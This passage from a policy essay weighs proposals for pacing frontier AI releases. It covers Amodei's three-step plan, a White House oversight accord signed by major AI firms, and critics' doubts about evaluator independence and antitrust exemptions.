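The best-known industry plan came from Anthropic's chief executive in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, with access much like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress.
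3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

His summary of these steps doesn't mention launch dates. The evaluators in step one would probably learn a company's release plans, which would be similar to receiving confidential notice of a launch. Anthropic committed to step one on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Step two could include a minimum testing period or something closer to agreed release windows. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of its own testing, but it might still need one to agree on launch dates with Anthropic.

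On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

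Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions any term on launch dates, advance notice or a minimum testing period. The accord therefore doesn't seem to fit any of the four designs, although an outside auditor might discover that a company had rushed its tests. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and could discuss testing times at those meetings. But the accord creates no legal requirements, so it would not protect them as a mandate would if they agreed to delay their products. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

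### The case against companies pacing themselves

Critics doubt that the companies should set their own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of OpenAI and about to go public. If all companies slow down together, the leader stays ahead.

Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a company would stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have those supervisors. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn much less might hope for a job there, while evaluators on similar pay would probably depend on the same funders as the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen auditing the energy company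 Enron.

This is a serious objection to relying on evaluators to enforce a testing period, but even an evaluator with no power to stop a launch could record when testing began, which tests the company dropped and whether the launch date moved. Outsiders lack that information in nearly every case of alleged rushing.

The request for an antitrust exemption has drawn similar suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors.

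A company may want both safety and protection from competitors, so a selfish motive doesn't prove that a plan would fail. Suspicion is most justified for agreed release windows, because the companies would control the calendar and could use it to delay a competitor's better product. A legal minimum testing period would give them less control, though they would certainly lobby over its length and exceptions. The government currently shows little interest in imposing one. When Trump announced the accord, he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.
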